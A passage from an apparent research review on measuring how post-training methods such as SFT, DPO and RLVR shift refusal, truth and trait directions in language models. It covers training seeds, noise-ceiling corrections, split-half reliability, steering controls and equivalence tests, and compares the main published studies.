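so the parent has nothing to learn from them, and any drift comes from the randomness of the sample and from the optimiser.

Each run also needs several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. Elcock and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both trained one model per condition, so they can't tell how far apart two SFT runs would have ended up. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference between two methods with $k$ seeds each is

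$$s\sqrt{2/k}$$

If $s$ is 6 points, about the variation Clark found between steering adapters, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 4.9 points with three seeds per method. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12 seeds per method. The obstacle is compute, since Elcock and colleagues used about 2,050 GPU-hours with one seed, including their tests.

### Matching how far each method has trained

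Matching only the number of updates is a poor basis for comparison. In the experiments by Elcock and colleagues, one SFT update used 64 answers and one GRPO update used 2,048 (16 answers to each of 128 problems). The learning rates differed too. Runs with equal learning rates and numbers of updates are still worth including, because they put about the same limit on how far the weights can move.

Researchers can save checkpoints often and compare the methods at the point where each has raised accuracy by the same amount, say 10 percentage points. Otherwise a method might seem less disruptive only because it taught the model little. They also need to try a wide range of settings for each method, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, because a single badly chosen learning rate could make either method look destructive.

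A further comparison matches the models on their KL divergence from the parent. If SFT rotates a direction further than RLVR does at the same KL, the size of the change in output doesn't explain the extra rotation. If the gap disappears, the method probably matters mainly through how much it changes the output. Because KL is itself a result of training, this comparison can help explain the difference between two methods but can't measure its full size.

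Matching models on KL alone would also leave much uncontrolled. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so KL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. KL depends, too, on the text used to measure it. A model can stay close to its parent on mathematics problems and move far from it on harmful requests, so a study of refusal should measure KL on both.

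### Why released pipelines can't settle the matter

In a released pipeline, the method, its position in the order and its data all change together. RLVR comes last, after earlier stages have made the larger changes. If every method moved a model half of the remaining distance to the same finished assistant, SFT would cover 50% of the original distance, DPO 25% and RLVR 12.5%. RLVR would move the model only a quarter as far as SFT, even though the methods were equally strong.

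Differences in training data could produce the same impression. For Tülu 3 8B, the SFT mix had about 30 times as many prompts as the RLVR stage. It also covered safety and general conversation, whereas the RLVR prompts all had answers or constraints that a program could check. A refusal direction might well stay the same during RLVR because hardly any of the training text involved refusing.

Training with RLVR before SFT would test the first explanation. If SFT still causes the larger rotation, its position isn't the reason. The RL-Zero branch of OLMo 3, which skips SFT and DPO, allows a partial test without new training. Comparing it with an SFT checkpoint from the same base model removes the effect of order, though the training data still differ.

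### Reading the same thing in every checkpoint

Researchers should give every checkpoint identical text and read the activations at the same token. This is easy to get wrong when models expect different formats. For Qwen3 8B, Nguyen and colleagues turned thinking mode on for reasoning SFT and off for SFT and ORPO, so the text just before the answer may have differed between checkpoints.

Running every test with and without the chat template shows whether a change is specific to chat. The cosine between a direction before and after post-training might be 0.95 on plain statements but 0.50 at the template's last token. Training would then have changed what the model computes when it is about to reply, but left its representation of the statements mostly unchanged. As a reference, the cosine between the plain and chat directions within a single checkpoint measures the effect of format alone.

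Researchers should choose the layer on data separate from the test set. With 100 test examples in each class and no real signal, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 32 independent layers would score around 0.58 rather than 0.5. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true inflation is smaller, but picking the layer on the test data always favours whichever checkpoint scored high by chance. Elcock and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers on held-out examples. Plotting the AUROC for every layer also helps, because training could move a concept to a different depth.

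Whose text the models read is a separate choice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed each vector from the checkpoint's own writing. If two such vectors differ, either the model represents the trait differently or it now writes different things. Two checkpoints and two sets of text give four combinations:

| | Parent's text | Trained model's text |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent reads** | Starting direction | Effect of the text |
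| **Trained model reads** | Effect of the representation | Both effects |

Fixed text, however, can miss a concept that a model represents only while producing the behaviour itself. Results from both fixed and model-generated text are therefore more informative than results from either alone.

Quality filtering can also leave some checkpoints with far fewer texts than others. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried different ways of eliciting evil text from one base model, 72% of the pairs based on descriptions passed their filter, compared with 14% of those based on dialogues. If pass rates differ as much between checkpoints, the directions computed from fewer texts will be noisier.

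### Correcting for noise in the directions

Noise lowers the cosine between two estimated directions even if the true directions are identical. Write the direction estimated in checkpoint A as $u_A = d_A + e_A$, where $d_A$ is the true direction and $e_A$ is the error from using a limited number of prompts. In thousands of dimensions, independent errors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. The length of the estimate is therefore given by

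$$\|u_A\|^2 \approx \|d_A\|^2 + \|e_A\|^2$$

Now estimate the direction again in the same checkpoint, with equally many new prompts. The errors contribute almost nothing to the dot product of the two estimates, so their cosine is

$$r_A \approx \frac{\|d_A\|^2}{\|d_A\|^2 + \|e_A\|^2}$$

This is the reliability of the direction. For two different checkpoints, the dot product is about $d_A^{\top}d_B$, but the errors still lengthen both vectors. Dividing by the two lengths gives

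$$\cos(u_A, u_B) \approx \cos(d_A, d_B)\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

An observed cosine of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 implies a true cosine of 0.60/√(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.80. The denominator, about 0.75, is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine we would expect to observe if the direction had not changed.

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction for ordinary correlations in 1904. *Measured or Real?* (2026) warns that it fails when an estimated reliability is near zero. If both reliabilities are 0.1, the correction multiplies the observed cosine by ten, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.2. It is then sensible to conclude that the data are too noisy for a useful corrected estimate.

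The correction also can't remove an error that affects every prompt in the same way. If a template triggers refusal-related activations, every estimate made with that template will include their effect. The estimates will agree closely, so the direction can be very reliable even if it represents something other than the intended concept.

**Measuring reliability.** Few researchers have twice as many prompts as they need, so the usual method is to split the prompts into two halves and compute a direction from each. Halves are noisier than the full sample, and the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

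$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

A cosine of 0.60 between halves becomes 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same two formulas to measurements of how irrelevant context disturbs models' answers. A single split can show high agreement by chance, so researchers usually average over many random splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes for comparisons between models and brain recordings.

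Related examples should stay in the same half of the data. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares two directions in medical data against a split-half ceiling and divides the data by patient. The equivalent for truth directions would be to keep all statements about one city together.

**Shared prompts.** Researchers normally run both checkpoints on the same prompts, which breaks the assumption of independent errors. A few oddly worded prompts can push both estimates the same way, and the dot product then gains an extra term:

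$$u_A^{\top}u_B \approx d_A^{\top}d_B + e_A^{\top}e_B$$

Suppose both true directions have length 1, their true cosine is 0.50, and each error has a squared length of 0.25, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If the errors are independent, the observed cosine is 0.50/1.25 = 0.40, and the correction, which divides by the reliability, restores 0.50. If the errors are identical, the observed cosine is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, and the correction raises it to 0.75, so a direction that has turned by 60 degrees would appear to have turned by only 41.

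Disjoint halves avoid this. One estimates both checkpoints' directions on each half, giving $u_{A1}$, $u_{A2}$, $u_{B1}$ and $u_{B2}$, and compares checkpoints only across halves:

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\cos(u_{A1}, u_{B2})\,\cos(u_{A2}, u_{B1})}}{\sqrt{\cos(u_{A1}, u_{A2})\,\cos(u_{B1}, u_{B2})}}$$

Each of these cosines compares two vectors computed from separate sets of prompts. Every vector comes from a half-sample, so the Spearman–Brown correction is unnecessary. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same kind of ratio for comparing observers' decisions.

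**How many prompts?** Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derived how reliability depends on sample size for a difference in means. With $n$ prompts per class, activations of width $m$, and class means $g$ noise standard deviations apart, it is about

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2m/(n g^2)}$$

For a width of 4,096 and a gap of 10 standard deviations between classes, the 128 prompts per class that Du and colleagues used for refusal would give a reliability of only 0.61. Reaching 0.95 would take about 1,560 per class. But Varshney found that harmful and harmless requests were 33 to 61 standard deviations apart in Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. If Llama 3.1 separates them about as well, 128 prompts per class are plenty, and sampling error can't explain the very low cosine that Du and colleagues report for refusal. It wouldn't explain Nabi's average cosine of 0.45 either, if reasoning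 and recall prompts are similarly far apart. Subtler concepts could need far more prompts.

Varshney's main experiment shows that a high cosine can also mislead. It compared refusal directions before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. At 4 bits the direction turned slightly, even though its cosine with the original was 0.965. Directions from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980, which varied by only 0.005 between splits, so noise alone doesn't explain the lower figure. Varshney measured this 0.980 ceiling inside the 4-bit model because quantization can make activations noisier. Further training can too, so each checkpoint needs its own reliability estimate.

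Even without prompt noise, two SFT runs with different seeds produce somewhat different directions, and the cosine between them sets a second ceiling on the similarity to expect between methods. If SFT runs have a corrected cosine of 0.85 with one another and 0.84 with RLVR runs, the choice of method has made almost no difference to the direction.

### Testing steering fairly

To compare steering across checkpoints, researchers should scale each vector by the activation length of the model they are steering, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. They should also apply both the parent's vector and the new model's own vector to the new model. If only the parent's vector fails, the direction has not transferred, but if both fail, the new model has become harder to steer.

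The baseline needs more care than it usually gets. Steering at zero strength adds nothing, so it should leave a model's score unchanged. But in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the Qwen ORPO model at zero strength scored 49.5% on 200 knowledge questions in one set of steering tests and 57.0% in another, though the two sets differed only in the layers they targeted. When they ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice, it switched between refusing and complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, even though it always chose its most probable token. Repeated runs would show how large a steering effect has to be to distinguish it from this variation.

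Random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in general. For sycophancy, the control vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used lowered the score in 8 of 10 tests, so comparing the real vector only with the unsteered model would understate its specific effect. They ran these controls on pretraining checkpoints. Post-trained models need their own controls because steering of the same strength might disturb them to a different degree.

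A single strength can also give the wrong impression. Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards refusal after SFT, with these results:

| Steering strength | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 32.8% | 24.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 30.0% |

At strength 10, the vector halved the success rate of attacks with no visible loss of accuracy, and accuracy fell sharply only at higher strengths. Full curves like this one let researchers compare checkpoints at the same loss of accuracy.

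Coherence checks catch the worst failures. When Nguyen and colleagues strongly steered one attention head of their Llama SFT model, the model wrote "I" over and over. A test that searches for phrases typical of refusals could count such output as a refusal. Coherence can also differ between vectors that have similar effects on the trait score. Two of the evil vectors from Moskvoretskii and colleagues each raised that score by about 12 points on average, but mean coherence was 56 out of 100 with one and 72 with the other.

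Averages hide a lot of variation between inputs. In one of the tests with those vectors, steering raised the evil score by 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5 across answers. A vector that strongly affects a few answers can have the same average effect as one that slightly affects them all. Researchers should report the whole distribution, including the share of inputs for which the score moved the wrong way, and compare the old and new vectors on the same inputs.

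Researchers should also treat the prompt as the unit of analysis, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. Their study has ten answers to each of 20 situations. If answers to the same situation have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

Braun studied steering for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each example in the data pairs a text that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference in activation between the two. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions to the average, and when the activations for the two kinds of text were further apart along the vector. Researchers could measure both properties in the parent and in every trained model. If training made the individual differences more scattered, a drop in steering might mean that one vector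 no longer describes the concept well, which transferring the old vector more carefully wouldn't fix.

### What counts as change, and what counts as none

Some checks test whether a probe detects the concept itself. The probe has to outscore a classifier based only on word counts. It also has to outscore probes trained on an untrained copy of the model, which can score highly when prompts are badly matched. Nabi also trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 0.48, about what guessing would give. This rules out memorisation of examples but not reliance on vocabulary, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to vocabulary.

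Comparing directions for unrelated concepts shows whether training affected one concept in particular or the space as a whole. However, testing many concepts makes false positives more likely. Seven concepts and three methods require 21 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be expected to look significant by chance. Elcock and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

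A claim that nothing changed needs an equivalence test, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may be close to zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test uses a margin, fixed in advance, from −δ to +δ, within which a change would be too small to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject a true change below −δ and the other to reject a true change above +δ. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

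Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and refusal falls by 1 point. With a standard error of 1, the interval runs from −2.6 to 0.6, which supports equivalence. With a standard error of 4, it runs from −7.6 to 5.6, so the result is indeterminate. The change is not significant in either case, so an ordinary test would treat the two cases alike. Elcock and colleagues used this procedure for behaviour but not for their separation ratios, so their claim that GRPO largely preserves concept directions has weaker support than their claim about behaviour.

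Only the lower limit matters for a cosine, so a study might decide beforehand to count a direction as having survived only if the whole confidence interval for the corrected cosine lies above 0.9. The interval should reflect variation between training seeds as well as between prompts. Varshney recommends that researchers who have not run such a test report that they detected no movement and avoid the word "preservation".

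### How the main studies compare

Among the main studies, only Nguyen and colleagues trained one parent model by different methods and then measured the angles between the resulting directions. They did not include DPO or RLVR.

| Study | Training | Estimating directions | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | SFT and Instruct models from different developers | Same text for truth, different templates for refusal; no noise ceiling | Model's own vector as yardstick; no scaling or random vectors |
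| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence, with different data | Each model's own text; no noise ceiling | Scaled vectors, model's own vector and coherence scores; random and shuffled vectors only before post-training |
| Elcock and colleagues | SFT and GRPO from one parent on nearly the same problems; one seed, different answers and learning rates | Layers chosen on held-out data; no angles; equivalence tests for behaviour only | None |
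| Nguyen and colleagues | SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO from one parent; one seed, different prompts for ORPO | Same prompts; resampling to check each direction's stability | Several strengths and a knowledge test; no random vectors |
| Nabi | One GRPO run by another developer; parent uncertain | Same prompts, similar in length; word-count baseline; no noise ceiling | None |
| Xia and colleagues | GRPO with the DiRL reward from known parents; no SFT or DPO for comparison | Old direction tested on new activations; final layer only | None |
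| Shenfeld and colleagues | SFT and GRPO from one parent on the same prompts; many settings, compared at equal task accuracy | No concept directions | None |
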